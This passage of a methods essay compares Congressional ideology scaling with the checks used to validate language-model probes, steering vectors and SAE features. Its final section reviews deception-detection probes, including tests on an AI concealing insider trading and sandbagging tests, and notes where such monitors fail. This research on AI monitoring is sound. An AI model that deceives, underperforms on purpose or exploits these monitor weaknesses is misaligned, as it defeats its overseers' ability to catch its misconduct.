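P(nay) = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − F(bx − a)).

The standard model applies to all other votes. The algorithm estimates the chance that each nay was a protest, reduces that vote's weight accordingly, and re-estimates everyone's position. It repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

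Suppose ρ is 0.05. For the Democrat at −1 in the earlier example, a sincere nay has a probability of 0.000045, so the chance that a nay was a protest is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000045), or 0.999, and the vote gets almost no weight. For a Democrat with an even chance of sincerely voting nay, the same calculation gives 0.095, and the vote keeps about 90 per cent of its weight. The method can therefore treat lone dissenters differently depending on the rest of their records. Jared Golden of Maine was the only Democrat to vote against a bill to expand background checks for gun buyers, and the model classifies this as a sincere conservative vote because the rest of his record is moderate.

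With a personal ρ, equally liberal members can also have different chances of voting nay, whereas the unfolding model gives members with the same position the same chance. Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee of California both have very liberal records, but only Ocasio-Cortez has cast many protest votes.

In the House of 2021 and 2022, the standard model ranked the Squad's six members between 56th and 187th most liberal. The corrected model put them in six of the seven most liberal places. This is weak evidence for the method, because Fowler and Lewis designed it with the Squad in mind. Campaign-finance scores provide a better test because they don't use votes. Among members of the majority party, the corrected scores agreed with them more closely than the standard scores did in 20 of 21 Congresses. The unfolding scores agreed more closely than the standard ones in 7 of 10. But defying party leaders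 may itself attract donors from the ideological extremes, so some of the added agreement could reflect rebelliousness rather than ideology.

The label "protest" also needs checking. In the House of 1903 and 1904, the correction moved Edward Vreeland, a New York Republican, from 95th most conservative to second. Fowler and Lewis suggest that he and a few others were protesting against the new Speaker, Joseph Cannon, who was taking unprecedented powers. Yet Vreeland later became an ally of Cannon and did not join the 1910 revolt against him. Fowler and Lewis acknowledge that something else may explain his votes.

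### How a good average hides the error

These corrections depend on very few votes. Fowler and Lewis estimate that fewer than 1 in 500 votes in the House between 1887 and 2022 were protests, and most members' scores hardly changed. In most Congresses, the old and new scores for the majority party correlate at close to 1.

The number of protest votes is also a poor guide to how much they distort the scores. They were most common between about 1933 and 1944, when they had little effect. The Congresses in which the Squad belonged to the majority party had fewer protest votes than usual but some of the largest distortions, because the protests came mainly from one end of the party.

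Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's figures for the first half of 2019 show how little of this appears in measures of fit. The table gives the percentage of votes that each model classified correctly:

| Members and votes | NOMINATE, one dimension | Unfolding model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole House, all votes | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Squad, all votes | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| Whole House, final passage | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| Squad, final passage | 88.8 | 95.5 |

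As with Ron Paul's votes, errors on so few members barely affect the overall figure. Classifying every vote of the Squad's four members correctly would have raised it by only 0.03 percentage points. Checking the fit for each member wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because NOMINATE classified the Squad's votes better than the average member's while putting the Squad in the wrong place. To find the problem, an analyst has to know to look at votes on final passage, where NOMINATE's AUROC for the Squad was 0.5, no better than guessing.

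Linear probes also assume monotonicity, because moving a hidden state h further along the probe's direction w always raises the score w·h. Suppose curt, polite and mockingly over-polite emails lie along a line in that order. A probe trained on curt and polite emails would give the mocking ones the highest politeness scores. A test set of only curt and polite emails couldn't reveal this error, however large. The researcher would need to include mocking emails and compare their scores with people's politeness ratings.

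### Measurement invariance

A score has measurement invariance if it means the same thing across groups, periods or contexts. Suppose that in context g, a score s depends on the construct t as

s = m_g + k_g·t + error.

If m differs between contexts, the score still ranks cases correctly within each one, but comparisons between contexts are wrong and a fixed threshold stops working. If k differs, a one-point gap means more in one context than in the other, and if k changes sign, the ranking reverses. An AUROC computed separately for each context reveals a reversal but not a change in m.

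Congressional votes alone can't establish invariance across periods, because moving every member and every bill's cut point by the same amount leaves the voting record unchanged. Analysts who compare periods have to assume that something stayed constant. Schickler and Caughey describe one such bridging assumption, that the curve relating a member's position to their vote is the same in both contexts.

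DW-NOMINATE links Congresses through members who serve in several of them. It holds each member's position constant within a Congress and lets it change only in a straight line over a career. For members who serve in only a few Congresses, the position stays fixed. Other methods link Congresses through bills that came up for a vote more than once. In a random-walk model, each member starts from their position in the previous Congress and can move in either direction.

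Using members as the link distorts the estimates when many of them move in the same direction. Suppose four of ten members move 0.5 to the right and the other six stay put. If the analyst holds the average position fixed, the four seem to move only 0.3 to the right and the six seem to move 0.2 to the left. Schickler and Caughey warn that their random-walk model has this kind of bias.

### The 1920s and the New Deal South

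Even a well-linked scale can change its meaning. In the 1920s, party lines were a poor guide to the main ideological disputes. *Polarization lost* (2022) describes how progressive Republicans opposed their party's establishment leaders, although members still usually voted with their party.

Schickler and Caughey measured the progressive side of that dispute by scaling 75 Senate votes that the Conference for Progressive Political Action, a coalition of unions and reformers, had used to judge senators. NOMINATE's first dimension explained 64 per cent of the variance in the resulting scores, and both dimensions together explained 76 per cent. The two dimensions explained 69 per cent among Republicans but only 36 per cent among Democrats. These figures can't establish which measure is wrong where the two disagree, and the coalition's list reflected its own priorities.

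John Nance Garner's record is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on either scale. Garner, a Texas Democrat and later Franklin Roosevelt's vice-president, backed the Republican Treasury Secretary's tax plan in 1921 and stood well to the right of progressive Democrats on taxation. Yet DW-NOMINATE places him at the far left of his party in the mid-1920s, to the left of even the well-known Chicago liberal Adolph Sabath. If the first dimension mostly reflected party conflict in those years, a Democrat who reliably opposed the Republicans would score far to the left whatever his views on taxes.

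The South's rapid change after 1936 creates a different difficulty. *The Unsolid South* (Caughey 2018) uses opinion polls to track white southerners' views on economic policy. In the late 1930s, whites in the typical southern state were over half a standard deviation more conservative than the average state on labour issues, such as unions and minimum wages. On other economic issues, such as pensions and taxes, they were at least half a standard deviation less conservative. By 1952, they were about one standard deviation more conservative on both sets of issues.

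Caughey's overall measure, "economic conservatism", is roughly a weighted average of conservatism on labour and non-labour issues. It followed the non-labour issues in the 1930s and the labour issues by 1942 and 1943. The shift happened because pollsters asked more about labour and those questions had become better at separating liberals from conservatives. Changing the weights can move a score even if nobody's opinions change. With labour conservatism fixed at 0.6 and non-labour conservatism at −0.5, raising the weight on labour from 10 to 90 per cent moves the overall score from −0.39 to 0.49.

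Caughey argues that the new weights reflect a real change in what liberals and conservatives were fighting about. That justifies the label "position in the economic conflict of the day", but not "support for a fixed set of policies". The change in weights can't explain the whole shift, because opinion on non-labour issues moved a long way by itself.

Roll-call scores for southern politicians have this problem, and DW-NOMINATE adds another by requiring each member's position to change in a straight line over time. If a senator's true positions in four Congresses were −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the best-fitting line would be flat at zero, and the senator would look like a moderate throughout. Schickler and Caughey found that a random-walk model fitted southern Democrats in the New Deal era better. Caughey (2012) had used such a model in *Congress, Public Opinion, and Representation in the One-Party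 South, 1930s–1960s* to show that southern members of Congress held diverse positions on economic issues, although many accounts treat them as a single bloc.

McCarty agrees that real changes of position can matter historically but raises two objections. Schickler and Caughey used only explicitly economic votes, which may account for some of the difference from DW-NOMINATE. They also didn't report the variance that controls how far a member can move between Congresses, which the analyst has to choose because the votes can't identify it. A very small value keeps members almost still, while a very large one makes their estimated positions in each Congress almost independent of those in the last. Without results for several values, readers can't tell how much of a senator's movement comes from the votes rather than from this choice.

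### Truth directions during a conversation

A language model's context can change within minutes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factuality on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with either answer already filled in, and trained the probe on its hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". Their main measure is a margin, summed over the questions:

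margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the false answer].

A negative margin means that the false answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange about "opposite day", in which the user asked for reversed answers and the model's scripted replies to two questions were false. The margin then turned negative, even for basic science questions. The probe might have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that only a direction that still worked under this reversal would fit.

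The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Another source had written the model's side of both conversations, and Gemma processed those turns as if they were its own. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect.

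General questions serve the same purpose here as repeated votes in Congress. Their correct answers stay the same, so they can be used to check whether the whole scale has reversed. It hadn't, but particular claims had changed position on it. The model's answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent in either conversation, but its accuracy fell from 86 to 36 per cent on the consciousness questions and from 78 per cent to zero on the chakra questions.

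Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play. When they had the model take both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side it was taking. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much less effect. "True according to the current role" is therefore a better label for the direction than "true".

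The evidence comes from a few conversations, and the right answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute, which is one reason Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The researchers could repeat only the opposite-day experiment in Qwen3 14B, another company's model, because it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even without a prior conversation.

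### One instruction, two readings

A single sentence in the prompt can also change a probe's readings. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instructed models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They trained classifiers for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applied the same classifiers to both personas. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

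On new uncontroversial statements, accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that a truth classifier built from SAE features fell from 97 to 88 per cent under the conservative persona. On controversial statements, the classifiers' outputs varied much more with the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the ordinary linear probe gave a median probability of "true" of 86 per cent with no persona, 98 per cent with the liberal persona and well below 50 per cent with the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the three morality classifiers gave median probabilities of "acceptable" of 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one.

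Whether massive fraud took place in the 2020 election doesn't depend on the prompt, so a probe whose reading of that claim changes with the persona isn't measuring only truth. The readings followed what the model would say in the role. Even when playing a conservative, the model rarely denied climate change, and many conservative claims stayed on the "untrue" side. The moral statements are a weaker test of the probe's accuracy because many of them have no agreed answer.

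Kozlowski and colleagues also re-estimated 33 directions within each persona, much as an analyst might scale each Congress separately. The "liberal" end of the political direction had a cosine of 0.39 with "good" under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative persona. The differences between the two personas followed much the same pattern across eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so they aren't noise. But averaging over the tokens of the user's message, instead of using only the last token, roughly halved them.

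A truth probe can therefore pass a test on ordinary statements and still fail on the claims people argue about. A researcher could test for this by putting the same disputed claims, with known answers, in several roles and conversations and comparing the probe's scores at a fixed threshold. Training on more contexts may help, but the opposite-day examples show that a probe can learn to handle one kind of reversal and still fail on another.

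### From Congress to the European Parliament

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, took the method behind the American ideology probes to another legislature. The targets were first-dimension scores, computed from votes with the NOMINATE method, for 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004. The prompts had the same form as those for members of Congress, with the name of the legislature changed. These are the correlations for the best attention head in each model:

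| Condition | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Names from Congress, non-political task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Probes for three Congresses from the same years reached 0.798 to 0.874, so the age of the European data doesn't explain the gap. Nourji suggests that the models have seen less English text about European politicians, or that the European left–right scale matches the American one imperfectly. The makeup of the two legislatures could also matter. A probe that detects only party can reach about 0.75 in a polarised Congress, but the European Parliament has several political groups and, at that time, had members from 15 countries, so no single distinction is likely to raise a probe's score as much.

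The last row is a control in which the model only had to spell each American politician's name backwards. The correlations are close to what party alone would give, so the model may retrieve a politician's party from the name even when the task has nothing to do with politics.

Nourji also ranked all the heads by how well they predicted the scores. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, but with the ranking for the spelling task at 0.48 to 0.62. This suggests that the models hold political information about both legislatures in mostly the same heads. It doesn't show that the models use the same direction for both, because Nourji trained a new probe for each legislature, and two probes on one head can have perpendicular weights.

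Testing whether the American direction keeps its meaning in Europe requires applying the American probe to European politicians without retraining it. Kim and colleagues did this for whole parties around the world, with mixed results. With individual members, a researcher could also check whether the probe ranks politicians correctly within each country and political group. If it did so about as well as a probe trained on European scores, one label could cover both legislatures.

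## Does changing behaviour along the direction prove the label?

Applying a probe to new politicians only shows how a model's activations vary. Interpretability researchers can also change those activations and observe the effect on the output, which is their strongest claim to an advantage over political scientists. They can run the same prompt with and without the change, hold everything else fixed, vary the strength of the change and repeat the experiment thousands of times. Political scientists who study Congress have to wait for an event that changes one thing about legislators and leaves the rest roughly the same.

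### Legislators who switch party

A change of party can help test whether ideal points reflect personal views or party. If they reflected only personal views, a switcher's score should stay the same, and if they reflected only party, it should move to the middle of the new party. Shor (2026), in *Out of Step, Out of Party*, collected 528 switches by American state legislators between 1974 and 2024. Those who moved between the two major parties shifted by about 0.60 on average, or two fifths of the typical gap of 1.5 between the party medians. Of the Democrats who became Republicans, 94 per cent grew more conservative, and 97 per cent of Republicans who became Democrats grew more liberal.

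Before switching, the typical Democrat who joined the Republicans was more conservative than about 91 per cent of the Democratic caucus. After switching, that legislator was less conservative than about 78 per cent of Republicans. The scores therefore reflect something about the individual legislator, but they also move when the legislator switches party, so neither simple account fits.

It is harder to say how much of the 0.60 is due to party, because legislators choose to switch, and those whose views have changed may be more likely to do it. Comparing switchers with members who stayed requires scores that can change over time for both groups. Voteview's *One Congress at a Time DW-NOMINATE (Nokken-Poole)* (2015) describes one way to get them, which is to estimate a single career-long position for everyone, hold the votes' cutting lines fixed, and then re-estimate each member's position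 in every Congress. *The Dynamics of Congressional Behavior*, a study of the years 1947 to 1997, found that switchers changed their voting significantly when they switched, while similar members who stayed in their party did not. That makes a general drift among such members unlikely, but the switchers could still have changed their minds. Shor found that the shifts are larger where party government is stronger. This is better evidence of party pressure, since a private change of mind wouldn't obviously depend on how strong party government is.

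Even a perfect comparison would leave the meaning of "party" ambiguous, because a switcher gets new leaders, new primary voters and new donors all at once. Democrats who left to sit as independents moved 0.43 to the right, compared with 0.58 for those who became Republicans. If the two groups are otherwise similar, most of the movement comes from leaving the old party rather than joining the new one.

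### A Congress without parties

The Confederate Congress is a more drastic comparison, because it had almost the same rules as the US Congress but no party organisation. According to Jeffery Jenkins's Broadstreet essay *HPE and the Confederate Constitution*, party lines were still visible at the convention that wrote the Confederate constitution in 1861. On a motion about federal money for public works, the delegates' former parties correctly predicted 31 of 39 votes. Guessing that everyone voted with the majority would have got 23 right, so using party halved the errors from 16 to 8. The convention's Democrats used their majority to ban protective tariffs and most federal spending on public works, the two main issues that had divided them from the Whigs.

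After that, the old parties had little to fight about and no longer ran the legislature. Jenkins and Napolio (2024) report in *Arming the Enslaved?* that former Democrats were in the minority on 7 of 19 committees in the first Confederate Congress, although they were nominally the majority party.

The familiar structure of voting largely disappeared in the Confederate House too. Jenkins found in 1999 that a spatial model fitted votes there much less well than votes in the US House. Former Democrats and former Whigs are scattered widely on a W-NOMINATE map of the Confederate House of 1864 and 1865. *Examining the robustness of ideological voting* (Jenkins, 2000) followed members who had served in both Houses and found that their positions in one poorly predicted their positions in the other.

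The missing parties may not be the only cause. All of these members came from slave states, so their US scores may have covered only part of the scale, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even if no member changes. The agenda had also changed. Jenkins and Napolio (2023), in *Political Parties, Congressional Politics, and the American Civil War*, reply that the same five subjects, from conscription to war finance, made up most of the votes in both wartime Congresses. This makes the agenda a less likely cause, although two legislatures can vote on slavery without having the same dispute about it.

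Jenkins also found that members' positions in the Confederate House were moderately stable from session to session, and increasingly so, even after Union troops had invaded their districts. Some consistent positions therefore developed without parties, but parties seem to produce much of the order that scaling methods recover. "Ideology" could still be a fair name for the American dimension, rather than "party loyalty", because parties may create that order by getting their members to adopt common policy views. Removing parties tests a cause of the votes, and doesn't settle whether the label correctly describes what the scores measure.

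### What a steering effect establishes

Steering doesn't prove the label either. If adding a direction reliably changes a model's output, we know the direction influences the output, which probe accuracy alone can't show. But a direction can combine several properties, and the effect may come from only one of them.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden state has two coordinates that are always equal in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. We can adapt it by letting the first coordinate represent a speaker's policy views and the second the speaker's party. The mean difference between conservative and liberal texts then points along (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) changes the output by 1, and a researcher who had labelled the direction "ideology" would count this as a success. But adding (1, 0)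 leaves the output unchanged, and adding (0, 1) changes it by 1, so the effect comes entirely from the party coordinate.

We could never have learned this from natural text, because the two coordinates are always equal there. The data would look the same whether the output depended on the first, the second or their average. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations can't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activations in a way natural text never does, unless we restrict how the output can depend on the activations.

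A steering experiment therefore needs controls that could embarrass the label. For an "ideology" direction, they might look like this:

| Control | What to do | What would count against "ideology" |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Steer along differences between randomly sorted texts, with an equal side effect on unrelated prompts | Policy positions shift as much |
| Rival directions | Steer along "party", then along "ideology" with the party component removed | Party works as well, or the effect disappears once party is gone |
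| Off-target outcomes | Measure length, tone, coherence and factual accuracy | These change as much as the policy positions |
| Removal | Delete the component along the direction | Policy positions stay the same |

Random directions of the same length are still a weak comparison, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction and may have very little component along the few that affect the model's behaviour. A fairer comparison is to sort the same texts into two arbitrary groups and subtract one group's average hidden state from the other's, which gives a direction along which real hidden states vary. The researcher can then equalise the side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

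Adding the direction can push a hidden state far outside its normal range, so a successful addition shows only that the direction can produce the behaviour. Removing the direction tests whether the model normally depends on it for that behaviour.

### Steering along a NOMINATE direction

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested whether directions trained to predict DW-NOMINATE scores affected other political tasks. The directions carried over well to detecting bias in statements but less well to simulated voting. Zhang's 2026 thesis of the same title gives figures for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

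For the bias task, each model judged whether 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative, while Zhang steered it at strengths from far left to far right. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average judgement, for different numbers of attention heads:

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
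| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to the thesis, a negative figure means that steering left made the model rate more statements as conservative. (The thesis describes scoring liberal as 2 and conservative as −2, which would reverse every sign but leave the disagreements between models.) Zhang's explanation is that a model rates statements relative to its own position, so a model steered left rates more of them as conservative. Steering LLaMA-3.1 left usually had the opposite effect, and Zhang suggests that later training had merged the model's ideology with its perception of bias.

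Each explanation is plausible, but a label that is compatible with either sign gains little support from this task. Neither explanation covers why the sign also changes within LLaMA-3.1 and within Qwen as the number of heads changes. For LLaMA-3.1, the direction may just make the word "liberal" or "conservative" more likely. Zhang could test this by having the model answer with letters whose meanings vary between prompts. The correlations measure how steadily the average moves with steering strength, not how far, so a correlation of −0.99 could describe a small effect.

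For the voting task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, all three models favoured Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, steering right moved LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen slightly towards Trump but made LLaMA-2 more likely to choose Biden. Zhang acknowledges that the persona may have fixed the answer so firmly that steering could hardly change it. Running the task without a persona would test this.

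Zhang also asked the model to rewrite partisan statements neutrally. Strong steering to the left added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while equally strong steering to the right soon produced incoherent text. This off-target effect makes the rightward result hard to interpret as conservatism.

The two versions of the work draw different conclusions about the label. The 2025 paper infers from the weak voting results that a model represents ideology in several partly separate structures. The thesis argues that a single dimension links a politician's identity, party, ideology and even visual style. If the thesis is right, "ideology" describes only part of what Zhang was adding, and we can't tell from the successes on bias detection and rewriting which part produced them.

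### Where steering vectors work and fail

An average steering effect can hide many failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector.

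Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Low agreement between the differences could also mean that the label covers more than one behaviour. If "power-seeking" covers asking for money in some examples and refusing to be switched off in others, the differences for the two kinds of example may point in different directions.

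Braun also compared steering vectors made from seven kinds of training prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. A researcher therefore can't conclude from a steering effect that they have found the one direction that represents a property. Similarly, the best probe for a property may not be the best direction for steering.

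In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the "logit lens", which applies a model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Billa measured how often this word was correct in each of 24 families of questions. The highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well mean-difference steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Accuracy reached about 0.70 on questions about continents, and steering in Llama-8B raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Accuracy stayed below 0.05 on questions about whether numbers are odd or even, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

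This success may not validate the label. Billa explains the pattern by how strongly the steering direction favours the target word once it passes through the output step. Steering that works this way may raise the probability of "Paris" without changing anything the model represents about Paris. A researcher could check by steering a prompt about London towards Paris and then asking which river runs through the city. An answer of "the Seine" would suggest that steering had changed more than the probability of one word.

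Billa's failed attempts at steering are just as informative. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a small trained network recovered the next word from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91 per cent accuracy, but the logit lens recovered nothing before layer 18. Billa measured steering by its effect on the target word divided by its disturbance of 50 unrelated prompts. This ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. Billa takes this to mean that the middle layers contain the answer in a form that mean-difference steering can't use. But the early layers may contain only "Wednesday", and the trained network may have learned that "Thursday" comes next.

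### SAE features that match but do nothing

A feature can also point in the right direction and have no effect when removed. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model that squeezes 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of those 22, the better SAE had a feature whose direction matched with a cosine of at least 0.90. In two cases the cosine was above 0.999, yet the SAE feature was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained the known feature, so removing it changed nothing. In a deliberately worse SAE, the same was true of 3 of 18 matches.

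Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 best matches in the worse SAE, only one of which reached the 0.90 threshold. The evidence from a real language model is thin. In GPT-2 small, 7 of 83 concepts had a good match, and one of those never became active.

The two near-perfect failures occur because a model can save space by storing two features at opposite ends of one axis, while the SAE feature for that axis can be active at only one end. Suppose "hot" is +1, "cold" is −1, and the SAE feature is active at the hot end. The feature is inactive in cold texts, so removing it there has no effect, but subtracting its direction can still make a text colder. Bal found this combination for five pairs in the artificial model, where removal did nothing but steering moved the target 143 to 310 times as much as the average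 other feature. Bal's term "causally inert" is too strong for these cases because it is true of removal but not of steering.

Guo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in four real language models. When Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the SAE feature that ranked first in a search based on activations barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results, but the mismatch was not limited to it. When removing a feature had any effect, probes correctly predicted the sign of the effect in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the activations, correctly predicted it in 91 to 97 per cent.

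Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that uses only the last token predicts zero for any feature that is active only on earlier tokens. The low figures therefore don't mean that probes are worse than chance. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. Gradients can help researchers choose which feature to edit, but they don't test its label because they don't show what the feature should be called.

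### The subspace illusion

An intervention can even create a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a hidden state from one prompt into another. If they copy only the component along a direction v of length 1, the hidden state h becomes

h + ((h′ − h)·v)v,

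where h′ is the hidden state from the other prompt.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every statement, but changing it would change the output. Let v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along v from a true statement, (1, 0), into a false one, (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second coordinate has changed, so v looks like the direction the model uses for truth. Yet patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because no later layer uses the first and the second is 0 in both statements.

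The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest patching effect, because the search can combine two coordinates, one that varies but is unused and one that is dormant but affects the output. In this example, the mean difference is (1, 0), and patching along it correctly has no effect. To check for this problem, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that later computation can use and the part it can't, then test whether the usable part works alone.

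Wu and colleagues replied in early 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions in Makelov and colleagues' experiments to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss every direction with an unused component. But the arithmetic above still holds, so a patching effect can't by itself show that the model normally uses the direction.

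### What a null result means

If changing a direction has no effect, the label may still be right. A thermometer measures the temperature of a room, even though moving its needle doesn't warm the room. Similarly, a probe can accurately measure a property from activations that the rest of the model doesn't use. In the example with two equal coordinates, the first tracks the speaker's views perfectly, although editing it never changes the output.

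The model may also use the property but store it in more than one place. Suppose the output is "conservative" whenever at least one of two coordinates is positive. In a conservative text, both are positive, so deleting either one changes nothing. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, but deleting both would change the answer. To find such copies, researchers can delete a direction, train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no probe works, then test the model with all those directions deleted. They should compare the result with deleting the same number of random directions, because removing enough of a hidden state will damage any behaviour.

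Other null results come from testing the wrong layer or token, as with Billa's sequences and the SAE features that are active only on earlier tokens. A researcher can check whether the method could have worked by steering at the same layer and strength with a direction already known to change the same output. If that direction doesn't change the output either, the null result is not evidence for or against the label.

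Changing the property in the text itself is also useful. If rewriting a speaker's policy views changes the model's prediction of their vote, but steering along "ideology" doesn't, the model probably uses those views without relying on that direction. If neither changes the prediction, the task may not depend on the speaker's views, and a different task would be a better test.

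## How would these checks apply to a direction labelled "deception"?

One might claim that a direction in a language model measures deception, so a developer can use it to detect when the model deceives a user. Researchers have published many probes with this label, with results ranging from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing. Both the probes and the definitions of deception behind them differ.

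### From a word to a score

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) describe four levels of measurement, from a broad idea to a number. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, and the systematized concept is the definition particular researchers adopt. Indicators are the procedures they use to score cases, and the last level is the scores. A measurement is valid if the scores can meaningfully be interpreted in terms of the definition. Whether the definition is good is a separate question. For example, scholars disagree about whether democracy is a yes-or-no matter or one of degree, and Adcock and Collier think each side should give reasons tied to its own research instead of insisting on what the word "really" means.

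"Deception" already splits at the second level. These invented cases show how:

| What the model does | Says something false | Says what it believes is false | Tries to mislead the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong date by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Plays a flat-earther at the user's request | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Lies in a bluffing game the user set up | Yes | Yes | Only within the game |
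| Lies about a product because the seller's instructions say to | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Picks true facts that leave a false impression | No | No | Yes |

Published work divides along these lines. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines lying as outputting false statements despite "knowing" the truth, and includes lies the model was instructed to tell. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) leaves out intent and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts the flat-earther's claims as lies, because they contradict what the default assistant believes and the user receives the same wrong information either way. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, want probes that don't flag harmless role-play. A probe that doesn't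 flag the flat-earther therefore meets Natarajan's standard but fails von Klinski's, even if everyone agrees about what the probe responds to.

A developer who worries about misled users could define deception as the model telling a user something it believes to be false when the user has no reason to think it is pretending. This definition covers the seller's lie but not the flat-earther or the bluffing game. It also excludes misleading selections of true facts, so a probe can miss those and still be valid, though the developer may need another probe to catch them.

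The definition depends on what the model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence, such as the result of a search the model has just run. The model may give one answer in a neutral setting and another under pressure. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Researchers need to settle this before they choose indicators, such as a probe, a mean-difference direction or a panel of human raters.

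### What the early probes learned from

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probe in 2025. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, Goldowsky-Dill's team inserted each simple factual statement as the model's own response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They discarded the last five tokens of each statement and trained a linear probe on the model's activations for the remaining tokens to predict which instruction it had received. On new scenarios, including one about concealing insider trading and one about deliberately underperforming on tests, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

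Both classes contain the same statements, so the probe can't have learned to separate them by topic, wording or truth. This rules out several alternative explanations that apply to ordinary truth probes. But the training labels record which instruction was given, so "playing a dishonest person" describes the difference between the classes more accurately than "deception" does.

Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets, where it averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 when the prompt told the model to convince the user of something, 0.518 on underperformance in tests, and 0.374 on a set in which a role or other pressure pushes the model to lie about facts it knows. In one example from that set, the model is instructed to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answers a question about software faults, and the probe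 flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

They also trained 2,000 probes with varied settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.5 per cent for the choice of facts. They conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive. The instructions did matter far more than the subject of the statements, but the experiment changed only the instruction to be dishonest, which isn't the same thing as an intention to deceive.

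In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on honest texts they had built to include surface features common in deceptive ones. Because every text was honest, any flag was a false alarm. They treat the results as evidence that a probe can respond to such features instead of deception.

### Lies that differ in kind

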